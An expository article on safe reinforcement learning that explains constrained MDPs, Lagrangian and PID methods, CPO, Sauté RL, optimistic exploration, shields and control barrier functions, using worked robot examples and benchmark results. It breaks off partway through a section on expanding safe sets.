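# Safe reinforcement learning with constraints, and cost functions designed by language models

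## Constraints, costs and dangerous exploration

Safe reinforcement learning studies agents that learn by trial and error in settings where some errors do harm. In its most common form, the agent receives a reward, which measures progress on the task, and a cost, which measures danger. It should make the reward as large as possible while keeping the cost under a fixed limit. A researcher usually defines the cost in a few lines of code about distances or speeds. A newer proposal is to have a large language model either write that code or judge the agent's behaviour directly. Whether this is worth doing depends on whether such costs make an agent less dangerous while it is still learning or only afterwards, and whether anyone can check that the cost measures the right thing.

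### Learning by trial and error

A reinforcement learning problem has an agent, which is the program that makes decisions, and an environment, which is everything the program acts on. At each time step, the agent observes the environment's state (such as a robot's position and speed), picks an action (such as a force on each wheel) and receives a reward, a number that depends on the state and the action. The environment then moves to a new state, usually with some randomness. An episode is a run of steps from a starting state to a stopping point. The agent's policy, written π, is the rule it uses to pick actions. In modern work, the policy is a neural network that outputs a probability for each possible action, and training adjusts the network to increase the total reward per episode.

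An agent starts with no information about which actions earn reward, so it has to explore by trying them. The usual exploration methods are crude. The agent picks a random action now and then, or treats every untried action as promising until experience shows otherwise. Neither method accounts for danger. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a factory robot arm learning to assemble widgets. Early in training, it may flail at random and hit someone nearby. A barrier around the arm would prevent this, but that isn't possible for a car learning in traffic.

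The phrase "safe exploration" goes back at least to 2008, when Hans and colleagues used it in a paper's title. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) established it as a named problem in AI safety by including it in a list of five practical research problems about accidents. The other four were negative side effects, reward hacking (scoring well in a way that defeats the designer's intent), oversight when good feedback is hard to obtain, and robustness when conditions differ from those in training. The paper's running example is an office cleaning robot, which should experiment with mopping strategies but not with putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

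Amodei and colleagues set dangerous exploration apart from other safety problems because an agent can cause harm even with a perfectly specified objective, if it doesn't yet have enough data to recognize the danger. Engineers often prevent such harm with a hard-coded override. For example, a robot helicopter can be programmed to override its policy and gain altitude whenever it comes too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand. Amodei and colleagues thought it unlikely that designers could list every possible failure for an agent that runs a power grid, so they called for a more principled approach.

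### The constrained Markov decision process

In 2019 Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed that the field standardise on the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, a formalism they took from a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. A plain Markov decision process is the loop above in mathematical form: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function r. The constrained version adds a cost function c, which gives each state and action a number for how unsafe it is, and a budget d. The problem is then to find the policy π that does the following:

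maximise E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]  subject to  E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and E_π is the average over the episodes the policy might produce. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. A problem can have several costs, each with its own budget. Definitions differ slightly. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, average the cost over the possible starting states, while Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, require the limit to hold from every starting state, which is stricter.

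Discounting gives late violations little weight. At γ = 0.99, which *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used in its benchmark runs, a violation at step 500 counts less than a hundredth as much as the same violation at step 0. Experimenters therefore tend to grade a policy on its total undiscounted cost per episode, and all the scores below use this measure.

OpenAI used the example of a self-driving car to explain why a constraint can work better than subtracting a penalty for danger from the reward. The car earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and the pay per trip is high enough, reckless driving is profitable. With a constraint, the designer instead picks an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure raises the fine until the car meets it. This adjustable fine is the Lagrange multiplier, λ. Ray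 and colleagues gave two reasons for preferring constraints. Designers cannot work out the correct fine from a safety requirement before training, and a fixed fine does nothing to ensure safety during training, even if it eventually produces a careful policy.

They also addressed the objection that a designer who can get a reward function wrong can get a cost function wrong too, so a constraint only moves the problem from the reward to the cost. They replied that methods for learning rewards from human data can also learn costs, and that prohibitions should transfer between tasks better than goals do. For example, "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building. They offered the claim about transfer as a conjecture, and the cost function still needs checking even if both points are right.

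### A robot with two routes

Suppose a delivery robot can reach its destination by a short route past a hazard or by a long route that is perfectly safe. The short route earns a reward of 10. On one short trip in ten, though, the robot slips into the hazard and spends 50 steps getting out, at a cost of 1 per step, so the short route has an expected cost of 5. The long route earns 6 and costs nothing. Ignore discounting. The budget d then fixes how often the best policy takes the short route:

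| Budget d | Trips by the short route | Expected reward | Trips that end in the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 100% | 10 | 10% |
| 2 | 40% | 7.6 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 6.4 | 1% |
| 0 | 0% | 6 | 0% |

With a fixed fine, the short route is always the better choice if the fine is below 0.8 per unit of cost and never the better choice if it is above 0.8, so a designer could not get the outcome in the second row by guessing a fine.

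The second row also shows the weakness of an average. The policy's average cost meets the budget of 2 exactly, but 96% of trips cost nothing and the other 4% cost 50 each, twenty-five times the budget. That may be acceptable if a unit of cost stands for a scuffed wheel, but if it stands for a time step spent on somebody's foot, the budget has permitted the harm it was meant to prevent.

### How strict a constraint can be

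Wachi and colleagues sort the constraints in common use into seven formulations. The average budget is the loosest kind. One step up, a designer can cap the probability that an episode contains any unsafe step at all. This is hard to optimise directly, so researchers often fall back on an inequality:

P(at least one unsafe step) ≤ E(number of unsafe steps)

A small enough average budget thus guarantees a small chance of any violation, but it can be stricter than necessary. To keep the robot's chance of a slip to 1% this way, the designer would set d = 0.01, which allows the short route on one trip in 500, although allowing it on one trip in ten would also meet the target. The bound is loose here because the unsafe steps come fifty at a time.

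Almost-sure satisfaction is stricter because it requires the total cost of an episode to stay within the budget with probability 1, not just on average. With a budget of 2, the robot can now never take the short route, since any short trip might cost 50, and its expected reward drops from 7.6 to 6. Wachi and colleagues write that constraints of this kind usually increase safety and reduce reward.

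A limit on each step differs from a limit on an episode's total cost. A robot that clips the edge of a hazard for exactly two steps on each trip satisfies an almost-sure budget of two unsafe steps but breaks a rule that forbids any unsafe step. Researchers have used per-step limits for planetary exploration and medical treatment, where one bad step may end the mission or kill the patient. Without discounting, an algorithm can also treat a total limit as a per-step limit that shrinks as cost accumulates, because an episode stays within its total budget exactly when no step's cost exceeds the budget remaining at that moment.

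When the limit d is zero, these levels are equivalent. Costs are never negative, so their average can be zero only if practically every episode costs zero, and an agent that satisfies the average rule therefore satisfies the strict ones too. But a policy that meets this limit may not exist. If the long route has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a slip, the delivery problem has no solution unless the robot is allowed to stay at home.

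Most published work sets a budget for average cost. Tomilin and colleagues call this the most widely adopted approach and use it in their benchmark, where a policy counts as safe if its average cost per episode, measured after training, is below 25.

### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

That figure of 25 was already the limit in Safety Gym, the set of simulated tasks that Ray and colleagues released with their proposal. Amodei and his co-authors had suggested in 2016 that researchers build a suite of toy environments full of pitfalls, and Safety Gym closely fits that description. A robot has to cross a cluttered floor to do a job. The robot can be Point, which turns and moves on a flat plane; Car, which has two driven wheels; or Doggo, which has four legs. The job is to reach a goal, press the right button, or push a box to a target. The clutter consists of hazards (circles on the floor that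 the robot can enter but should not), fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons, and moving objects called gremlins. By default, the cost is 1 on any step with an unsafe contact and 0 otherwise. Every episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a limit of 25 allows unsafe contact on 2.5% of them.

The Goal task appears most often in later experiments. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page, the reward at each step is proportional to how much closer the robot has moved to the goal. The robot gets a bonus when it arrives, and a new goal then appears. Level 1 has eight hazards, plus one vase that carries no cost. Level 2 has ten hazards and ten vases, all of which carry a cost. The robot senses these objects through a simulated lidar, a ring of 16 distance readings for each type of object. The simulator reshuffles the layout at the start of every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a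 path.

Ji and colleagues built Safety-Gymnasium to succeed Safety Gym, whose underlying physics interface was no longer supported. It keeps the old robots and tasks and adds others, including an ant, a racing car, tasks with a speed limit, camera input, and tasks for several agents at once. It also includes a library of 16 algorithms. According to its documentation, the hazard cost grows with the robot's depth inside the circle. Results from the two benchmarks therefore need careful comparison, because 25 units of such a cost no longer means 25 unsafe steps.

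On the easier Goal task with the Point robot, Ji and colleagues found that PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores cost, earned a reward of 26.3 at a cost of 48.2 per episode. PPO-Lag, which adds an adjustable penalty for cost, earned less than half as much reward, and its cost of 37.6 was still well over the limit. TRPO-Lag, which applies the same kind of penalty to a different base algorithm, stayed under the limit with a cost of 22.9 and earned a reward of 19.0. In 2026, Tomilin and colleagues used a much faster simulator and ten independent training runs per method. They found that none of seven popular algorithms was best across tasks, and that learning safe policies from camera images remained largely unsolved.

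### Violations during training and violations afterwards

The scores in the last paragraph describe only finished policies. They exclude constraint violations that occurred during training, including those in runs the experimenter later discarded.

Dangerous exploration hardly matters when an agent learns entirely in a simulator. A simulated robot can drive through a simulated vase a million times and waste only electricity. On a physical robot, each of those contacts happens to a real object or a real person. Simulator research often repeats each method ten times and also searches over settings, which on a physical robot would mean ten or more separate periods of clumsy trial and error. Many projects train a policy in simulation first and then continue training it on the physical machine. Amodei and colleagues expected that some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary,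 because no simulator captures every complex situation.

Algorithms that limit cost at every step tend to have proofs of safety during training more often than those that limit average cost. Wachi and colleagues mark whether each algorithm in their survey is proven safe during training or only after learning has converged. Of the algorithms they list that learn by acting, only one with a limit on average cost, DOPE, is proven safe during training, while nearly all of those with a limit at every step are. Offline learning avoids the risk of unsafe actions during training because the agent learns from recorded data without acting.

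Benchmarks have given training violations less attention than final scores. Gronauer (2022), in *Bullet-Safety-Gym*, left safe exploration during training out of scope, although the software could have been used to study it. Ray and colleagues measured training violations with a cost rate, which is the sum of all costs over training divided by the number of steps. Averaged over 18 Safety Gym tasks with three runs each, the final policy's excess over the budget under PPO-Lagrangian (their name for PPO with the adjustable fine) was 2.6% of plain PPO's, but the cost rate over training was still 24.5% of PPO's.

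Those two percentages are not on the same scale, since the first counts only cost above the permitted 25 and the second counts all cost. The second is still evidence that a constraint can reduce danger during learning, in this case by about three quarters. Part of that reduction may have come from agents doing less of the task and so running into fewer hazards. The constrained agents earned only 24% of PPO's reward, and on the four-legged robot PPO-Lagrangian earned none.

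The Point and Car robots trained for ten million steps. A run that kept to the budget in every episode could include 250,000 unsafe steps, and this measure would still count it as satisfying its constraint throughout. That is a respectable result for a simulated robot among simulated vases, but it would be unacceptable for a machine working next to people.

Better tuning would not bring the number to zero. Ray and colleagues pointed out that standard algorithms of this type, which don't store past experience or model the environment, "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them".

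## How algorithms keep average cost within a budget

Most algorithms for this problem adjust a penalty on cost while the agent trains, as in OpenAI's example of the self-driving car. Others limit how much the policy can change at each update, or add the remaining budget to what the agent observes. The algorithms differ a good deal in how often the agent exceeds the budget before it learns to stay within it.

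### The Lagrange multiplier

Write J_R for a policy's expected total reward and J_C for its expected total cost. A Lagrangian method folds the reward and the budget into one expression:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The method scores each policy by the lowest value L can take over all λ ≥ 0, then looks for the policy with the highest score. This gives the same answer as the original problem. If a policy is over budget, J_C − d is positive, so raising λ lowers L without limit and the policy can't be chosen. If a policy is within budget, L is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals J_R, so these policies are ranked by reward.

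In practice, an algorithm alternates between two small steps. It changes the policy to raise L, which is ordinary reinforcement learning with r − λc as the reward. Then it changes λ to lower L. The slope of L with respect to λ is −(J_C − d), so a downhill step of size η is:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

The penalty on cost rises after an epoch (one round of data collection and updating) in which cost was over budget, and falls after an epoch in which it was under.

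In the delivery robot example with a budget of 2, the short route is better only while the fine is below 0.8. λ starts at 0, η is 0.3, and the robot first takes the short route on 20% of trips. After each epoch, the algorithm updates λ and then raises or lowers that share by up to 40 percentage points to favor whichever route is now better.

| Epoch | Trips by the short route | Average cost | λ after the epoch |
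|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 60% | 3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 100% | 5 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 60% | 3 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 20% | 1 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 0% | 0 | 0.6 |

The fine is still zero when the first over-budget epoch begins. It passes 0.8 only after epoch 3, when every trip already takes the short route. It then keeps climbing to nearly twice the correct value, because epoch 4 is over budget too. By epoch 6 the robot has stopped taking the short route and earns 6 per trip, although it could have earned 7.6 within the budget. The fine has dropped below 0.8 again, so the robot goes back to the short route, and in epoch 8 its average cost is 4.

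The average cost over the six epochs is 2.17, which looks almost within budget, even though half the epochs went over. Ray and colleagues acknowledged that their cost rate over training has this weakness, since a run whose cost swings widely can get the same score as a steady one.

### PPO-Lagrangian and the PID controller

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) runs the current policy for a batch of steps, then estimates each action's advantage, or how much better the action turned out than the policy's average from that state. It makes the better actions more probable and clips the change so that one batch can't move the policy far. PPO-Lagrangian also trains a second network to predict cost, estimates a cost advantage in the same way, and updates the policy on the reward advantage minus λ times the cost advantage.

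For the Point and Car robots in Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues used batches of 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes. Ten million steps of training therefore contained about 333 updates, and the robot's policy stayed the same for 30 episodes between updates, even if it was violating the constraint. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy may violate its constraints while the multiplier is still adapting, and that the method is not a hard safety filter, which checks each action before the agent takes it.

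In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) saw swings or slow-settling overshoots in most of the Safety Gym environments they tried. They recognised the pattern from control engineering, where adding up past excesses, as the usual update does, is called integral control. A badly tuned integral controller lags a quarter of a cycle behind what it controls. (In the table above, cost peaks in epoch 3 and λ in epoch 4.) The proofs that Lagrangian methods converge also rely on λ changing more slowly than the policy, which implies that many over-budget policies may come and go before the fine takes full effect.

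Their remedy was the PID controller, a standard device in engineering, which adds a proportional term and a derivative term to the integral one:

λ = max(0, K_P(J_C − d) + K_I·I + K_D·max(0, J_C − previous J_C))

Here I is the running sum of excesses, which never drops below zero, and the designer chooses the three K values. The proportional term reacts to the current excess. The derivative term reacts to rising cost, even while cost is under budget. If K_P and K_D are zero, the rule is the ordinary update.

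Suppose the delivery robot's K_I is still 0.3 and the other two settings are 0.2. After epoch 2 the fine is 0.9 instead of 0.3, so the robot turns back before it reaches 100%. Its cost then alternates between 1 and 3, because steps of 40 points are too large for it to settle at 40%. The peak cost falls from 5 to 3, but the robot still has to go over budget before the fine takes effect.

Stooke and colleagues scored training by summing the excess over budget across all updates. Adding the proportional term lowered this sum in all four environments they plotted, over a wide range of K_I, with four runs per setting. A very large K_I also removed the swings, but it made the fine jump between extremes and reduced reward. The derivative term prevented overshoot on the four-legged robot's button task with a budget of 200, which permits unsafe contact on a fifth of all steps. *Enhance the Safety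 in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces PID with active disturbance rejection control, another engineering controller, and reports that the final policies for two speed-limited robots had lower cost and fewer violations than with PID.

The most recent work on the multiplier, *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026), addresses the delay. For a fixed policy, the best λ is zero when average cost is under budget and as large as the algorithm permits when it is over. A common way to smooth this jump still leaves λ at zero until cost exceeds the budget. The paper's rule computes a second average cost that gives more weight to high-reward episodes, and λ turns positive once the two averages together exceed d. For the delivery robot, this would happen after epoch 1, since the high-reward trips use the short route.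 On HASARD, a set of first-person game tasks with camera input, PPO with this rule earned more reward than the human baseline in six of 18 settings while keeping average cost within budget. The paper's proofs cover policies stored as tables, not neural networks.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, wanted every policy along the way to respect the budget, and not only the last. Their algorithm, CPO, computes the weight on cost from scratch at each update instead of letting it drift up and down. Given the current policy π_k, it looks for a new policy π that has the highest expected reward advantage and meets two conditions:

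J_C(π_k) + E[A_C] / (1 − γ) ≤ d  and  KL(π, π_k) ≤ δ

The left-hand condition requires the new policy's predicted cost to fit the budget. A_C is the cost advantage of the new policy's actions, which the algorithm estimates from episodes run with the old policy. The prediction assumes that both policies visit the same states. This is roughly true only if the policies are similar, so the right-hand condition limits how much they can differ. KL measures how far apart their action probabilities are, averaged over states, and the policies within distance δ of the old one make up the trust region.

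Achiam and colleagues proved a limit on how badly one such update can go wrong:

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)²

ε is the largest expected cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy has in any state. This is the "near-constraint satisfaction" for which CPO is known, and it is weaker than it sounds. Put in γ = 0.99 and a small trust region of δ = 0.01, and the right-hand side is d + 1,400ε. If cost is at most 1 per step, the discounted total can never exceed 100 anyway, so the bound excludes nothing unless ε is below about 0.07. A stricter update that provably stays within budget does exist. It needs a starting policy that is already within budget, and its steps are too small to be useful at discount factors near 1.

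CPO's working algorithm departs from the theory in several places. It approximates reward and cost as linear near the current policy and estimates both slopes from a finite sample of episodes. A line search shrinks any step that fails the conditions, but it checks them against the same sample. If the policy has already gone over budget and no step within the trust region can fix that, CPO ignores reward for that update and takes a step that only lowers cost.

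In most experiments, Achiam and colleagues left some margin by adding to the cost a learned model's estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed time. On simulated robots that ran in circles or gathered apples among bombs, CPO held cost close to the limit for nearly all of training. A Lagrangian method with the same trust region usually ended within budget but strayed outside it during training. Starting its multiplier at 1,000 kept the simplest robot within budget but could greatly reduce its reward. They argued that a high starting value wouldn't help in general, because the multiplier falls while the agent stays within budget, and the agent may then learn a skill that requires a higher one. Their four-legged robot kept roughly to its limit until it learned to run, at about iteration 350.

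### Adding the remaining budget to the state

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) changes the environment and leaves the learning algorithm as it is. The agent observes how much of its budget is left in the current episode, and once this falls below zero, a fixed penalty replaces the reward on every remaining step. The policy can then take risks while enough budget remains and take fewer as it runs out. The budget also becomes a limit on each episode instead of on the average over episodes. On a double pendulum, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO met an average budget by taking few risks from some starting positions and many from others. On a simpler pendulum, the Sauté versions stayed within budget in every test episode.

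In their 2026 benchmark, Tomilin and colleagues found that PPO with Sauté finished within the average budget in only a quarter of 24 task settings and mostly behaved like plain PPO. Sootla and colleagues, who proposed Sauté, wrote that it doesn't address violations during training.

### Learning about danger by causing it

All of these methods learn about danger from costs that the agent has already incurred. The Lagrange multiplier rises after the average cost goes over budget. The network that predicts cost trains on recorded costs, and CPO estimates its cost slope from recorded episodes. Until a robot touches a vase, its records contain no cost for doing so, so these methods estimate no benefit from steering around vases.

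Tuning the multiplier λ can't correct a cost estimate that misses a danger. λ is a single number that weights cost equally in every state, so it doesn't distinguish dangerous states from safe ones. If the estimated cost of a dangerous state is zero, the penalty there is zero even when λ is 1,000.

The method works worst when dangers are rare. Suppose a policy causes an accident in one episode out of 1,000, and the algorithm updates after every 30 episodes. About 97% of batches will contain no accident. After each of those, the algorithm records an average cost of zero and lowers the fine if it was above zero. This hardly matters if the accident is a scuffed wheel, because the wheel can be scuffed many times until the estimate is right. But if the accident is an injury, the method can only begin to work after somebody has been hurt, and it probably needs several injuries before it works well.

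### Training cost in published comparisons

Many benchmark studies compare only the reward and cost of the final policy, as *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) notes. Ray and colleagues' comparison from 2019 is an early exception. It gives every figure as a share of plain PPO's, averaged over 18 Safety Gym environments:

| Algorithm | Final reward | Final cost above budget | Cost over all of training |
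|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 24% | 3% | 25% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 33% | 2% | 27% |
| CPO | 78% | 59% | 65% |

CPO, the algorithm with a guarantee for every update, did worst on both measures of safety. Ray and colleagues blamed its approximation errors and inferred that their environments were harder than those in the 2017 paper. They had also left out the learned failure predictor that gave CPO its margin, so they weren't testing quite the same algorithm. Three runs per environment is also weak evidence. When Tomilin and colleagues measured how much results vary between runs, the 95% confidence interval after three runs still extended about 40% above and below the mean. The gap between CPO and the Lagrangian methods is probably too wide to be explained by this variation, but the gap between the two Lagrangian methods may not be.

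CPO had similar results in *SteinGate* (2026), which proposes a rival method. In that paper's training curves, CPO stays near or above the cost limit, and the Lagrangian baselines stay above it. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a benchmark of industrial planning problems, also plots eight algorithms' constraint violations during training.

Tomilin and colleagues measured the excess over budget at each point in training, averaged it over the run and divided it by the budget, for four algorithms on their easiest level with ten runs each. PID had less excess than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either went over. P3O, which raises a penalty when the policy is over budget, had the largest excess on every task except one. On a humanoid with a speed limit, its average excess was larger than the whole budget. Yet P3O is the strongest of their methods when judged only by final policies, with the highest reward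 among safe policies in eight of 24 settings, so choosing an algorithm by final scores alone would mean choosing the one that exceeded the budget most during training.

On the same humanoid task, three of the four algorithms went over budget during training, and all four finished within it. FOCOPS, the only one that never went over, barely learned the task. PID's advantage may also be limited to easy tasks. Its final policies were within budget on all eight tasks at the easiest level but on only four at the next level, where PPO-Lagrangian's were within budget on all eight. Tomilin and colleagues report how far cost exceeded the budget during training for the easiest level only.

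### Exploration with a cost limit

Learning more from each step is one way to cause less harm in training. PPO and CPO are on-policy methods, which discard each batch of data after using it. Off-policy methods store past experience and train on it repeatedly, so they need far fewer steps. However, they can collect data with a policy other than the one they are training. Some try the actions with the highest plausible reward to find good ones sooner, and a budget on the trained policy does not limit the cost of those actions.

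*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) introduces COX-Q, an algorithm that limits cost during exploration. It trains several networks to predict reward and cost, and treats disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. The agent explores in the direction of higher plausible reward when predicted cost is within budget. If predicted cost is over budget, the algorithm looks for a direction that gives up no reward and adds no cost. It then shortens the step, to zero if necessary, so that exploring doesn't push predicted cost over the limit. It also shrinks the overall range of exploration if recent costs have been too high.

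On four simulated robots with speed limits, over ten runs, COX-Q kept the cost of data collection near or below the budget, especially from the middle of training onwards, while its test cost was close to zero. Li and colleagues then tried it on a driving simulator with three scenarios: overtaking, a left turn at an intersection without lights, and a T-junction. They counted how often the car crashed or left the road during 512,000 steps of training per scenario, leaving out the first 5,120, and again in 2,000 test episodes per scenario. Added up over the three scenarios, the counts are:

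| Algorithm | Crashes and road departures in training | The same in 6,000 test episodes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with PID | 14,179 | 918 |
| Off-policy Lagrangian (SACLag) | 5,290 | 288 |
| Off-policy with cautious cost estimates (CAL) | 3,958 | 253 |
| Optimistic exploration without a cost limit (ORAC) | 10,641 | 152 |
| COX-Q | 4,582 | 138 |

The limit on exploration seems to work. COX-Q had fewer than half as many accidents as ORAC in training, and slightly fewer in testing. ORAC's cars also ran out of time in 985 test episodes, compared with five for COX-Q. But CAL, which doesn't explore optimistically, had the fewest training accidents in all three scenarios, though it had nearly twice as many as COX-Q in testing. The best method therefore depends on whether one counts accidents during training or afterwards. Each result comes from a single run, so the closer comparisons could easily be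 reversed in another run. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to PPO, since 512,000 steps is very little training for an on-policy method.

Even the lowest of these totals is almost 4,000 accidents, although the cost budget was practically zero. COX-Q can avoid only the costs that its networks predict, and those predictions are poor early in training. On Safety-Gymnasium's navigation tasks, where most steps have zero cost, the networks at first underestimated cost, and the agent went over budget in both training and testing. Removing COX-Q's exploration rule made little difference on these tasks. Li and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle on such tasks is underestimated cost rather than exploration. For early training, they suggest borrowing from methods that identify states from which the agent can still avoid a violation, or that learn a model of the environment and use it to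 look ahead.

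## Preventing violations while the agent learns

An agent can't learn to avoid its first collision from its own mistakes, so it needs other information. This can be a rough model of the environment, a set of states that someone has already checked for safety, a limit on how abruptly conditions change, or a cautious policy that already works. Researchers have used each of these to build methods that allow few or no violations during training, but the proofs hold only if the information is correct.

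A method that prevents violations has to keep the agent out of infeasible states as well as forbidden ones. An agent in an infeasible state has broken no rule yet, but no sequence of actions will keep it from breaking one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before it reaches the edge. Looking one step ahead isn't enough, because by the time the next step would take the car over the edge, it is too late to stop.

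### Shields

A shield checks each action before it reaches the environment and blocks any that could end in a violation. Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield before training, from a rule and a model of the environment that the designer supplies. The rule is written in temporal logic, a notation for stating what must hold over time. The model, which they call an abstraction, is coarse and has a finite number of states, but it must allow for everything the real environment might do.

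Their worked example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second, and flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while a valve is open. The agent has to learn when to open the valve so as to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new position for at least three seconds, to limit wear. With G for "always" and X for "at the next step", this is the part of the rule about overflowing and closing the valve:

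G(level < 100) ∧ G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

A program then treats the problem as a game against a hostile environment. It starts with the set of all states that don't break the rule, removes any state where every available action might lead outside the set, and repeats this until nothing more is removed. From any remaining state, the controller can obey the rule forever, whatever the environment does within the limits of the abstraction. The shield permits an action only if it is certain to lead to one of these states. For the tank, the shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the valve must then stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres, and the abstraction counts anything over 99 litres as too full.

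A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions, or it can replace an unsafe action that the agent has chosen. In the second case, the learning algorithm can either penalise the unsafe action or credit it with the reward that the replacement earned. An agent that receives the credit never learns to avoid unsafe actions, and even a penalty doesn't guarantee that it will. A shielded agent can therefore be safe throughout training and still end with a policy that is unsafe without the shield, so the shield has to stay on after training. A Lagrangian agent, by contrast, often violates its constraint while learning and ends with a safe policy.

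In a simulation of a car driving around a block, the shielded agent never crashed, while an unshielded one was still hitting walls when the experiment ended. The shielded agent also learned faster. The car's shield took only two seconds to compute because its abstraction tracked only which walls were within 60 pixels. In the Atari game Seaquest, the agent learned from the screen image, but the shield read the submarine's depth, its oxygen level and the number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. A real submarine would need a reliable sensor for each.

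The proof no longer applies if the real environment does something that the abstraction rules out. If a faulty inlet delivered 3 litres per second, the shield would still permit opening the valve at 93 litres, and the tank could overflow within three seconds. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for an approximate model the main downside of their approach, but argue that it is unavoidable wherever the safe actions depend on the state of the environment.

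### Control barrier functions

This kind of shield needs a finite model. For robots and cars, whose positions and speeds vary continuously, engineers often use a control barrier function instead. This is a function h of the state that is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside it. Every action must satisfy the inequality

h(sₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − η) h(sₜ)

where η, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the agent may approach the boundary. At η = 1, the next state only has to be safe. At η = 0, the agent may not get any closer to the boundary at all.

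Suppose a robot must stay at least 1 metre from a wall, so h is its distance from the wall minus 1. The robot is now 3 metres away, so h is 2, and the designer has set η to 0.25. After the next step, h must be at least 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, so the robot may move at most 0.5 metres closer. The policy's action would move it 0.8 metres closer, so the safety filter adds a correction of −0.3 and the robot moves 0.5 metres. The next two steps are limited to 0.375 and about 0.28 metres, so the robot slows down as it nears the 1-metre limit and never crosses it.

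Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, add a filter of this kind to standard learning algorithms. At each step it solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖a‖ + Kε  subject to  h(sₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − η) h(sₜ) − ε

Here a is the correction to the proposed action, and ε is the amount by which the result falls short of the inequality. K is so large (about 10¹²) that ε is practically zero whenever some possible correction satisfies the inequality. To predict the next state, the filter combines a rough physical model with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates an unknown function from data and gives an error range for each estimate. The inequality must hold even at the unfavourable end of that range. In the wall example, if the robot might slip 0.1 metres further than intended, the permitted first step shrinks from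 0.5 to 0.4 metres. If the robot never slips, it gets no closer to the wall than 1.4 metres, because at that distance the allowance for slipping uses up the whole step.

In one test, a simulated pendulum had to stay within 1 radian (57 degrees) of upright, and the mass and length in the physical model were 40% too high. The filter kept the pendulum in range throughout training, while the same algorithms without it let the pendulum go far outside. In another test, the agent drove the fourth of five cars in a line and had to keep 2 metres from its neighbours. Filtered agents always kept that distance, while almost all the unfiltered trials had collisions, even late in training. One of the filtered algorithms never learned to drive well, but it still never violated the distance limit.

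Cheng and colleagues also train a second network to reproduce the filter's past corrections, and they add its output to the policy's proposals. The policy then improves on the corrected behaviour instead of repeatedly proposing the same collision. On the pendulum, the filter at first made frequent corrections to hold the angle at the edge of the permitted range, but by the end of training it made none. In the trials they showed, the agent had become safe without its filter, unlike many shielded agents.

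Finding a valid h is the difficult part. The robot in the example can stop instantly, but a car travelling at 10 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. If h measured only distance, it would still be positive when the car was 6 metres from the line, even though the car could no longer avoid crossing. A valid h has to allow for the stopping distance, which depends on the speed, the brakes and the road. Cheng and colleagues assumed that the designer already had a valid safe set, and acknowledged that computing one is difficult and computationally demanding. Without one, their filter can only keep the violation as small as possible.

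### Expanding a known safe set

Designers who aren't sure which states are dangerous tend to restrict the agent too much. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) criticises hand-designed safety filters for confining agents to needlessly small regions. The alternative is to start in a small region that is certainly safe and let the agent enlarge it.

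This requires an assumption about states the agent has never visited. The usual one is Lipschitz continuity, which puts a limit L on how much a quantity can change per unit of distance. Let g(s) measure how safe state s is, with any value of at least h counting as safe (h is now a fixed threshold). If measurements show that g is at least l at a state s′, then for any other state s:

g(s) ≥ l − L · ‖s − s′‖

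If the right-hand side is at least h, the agent can treat s as safe without having been there.

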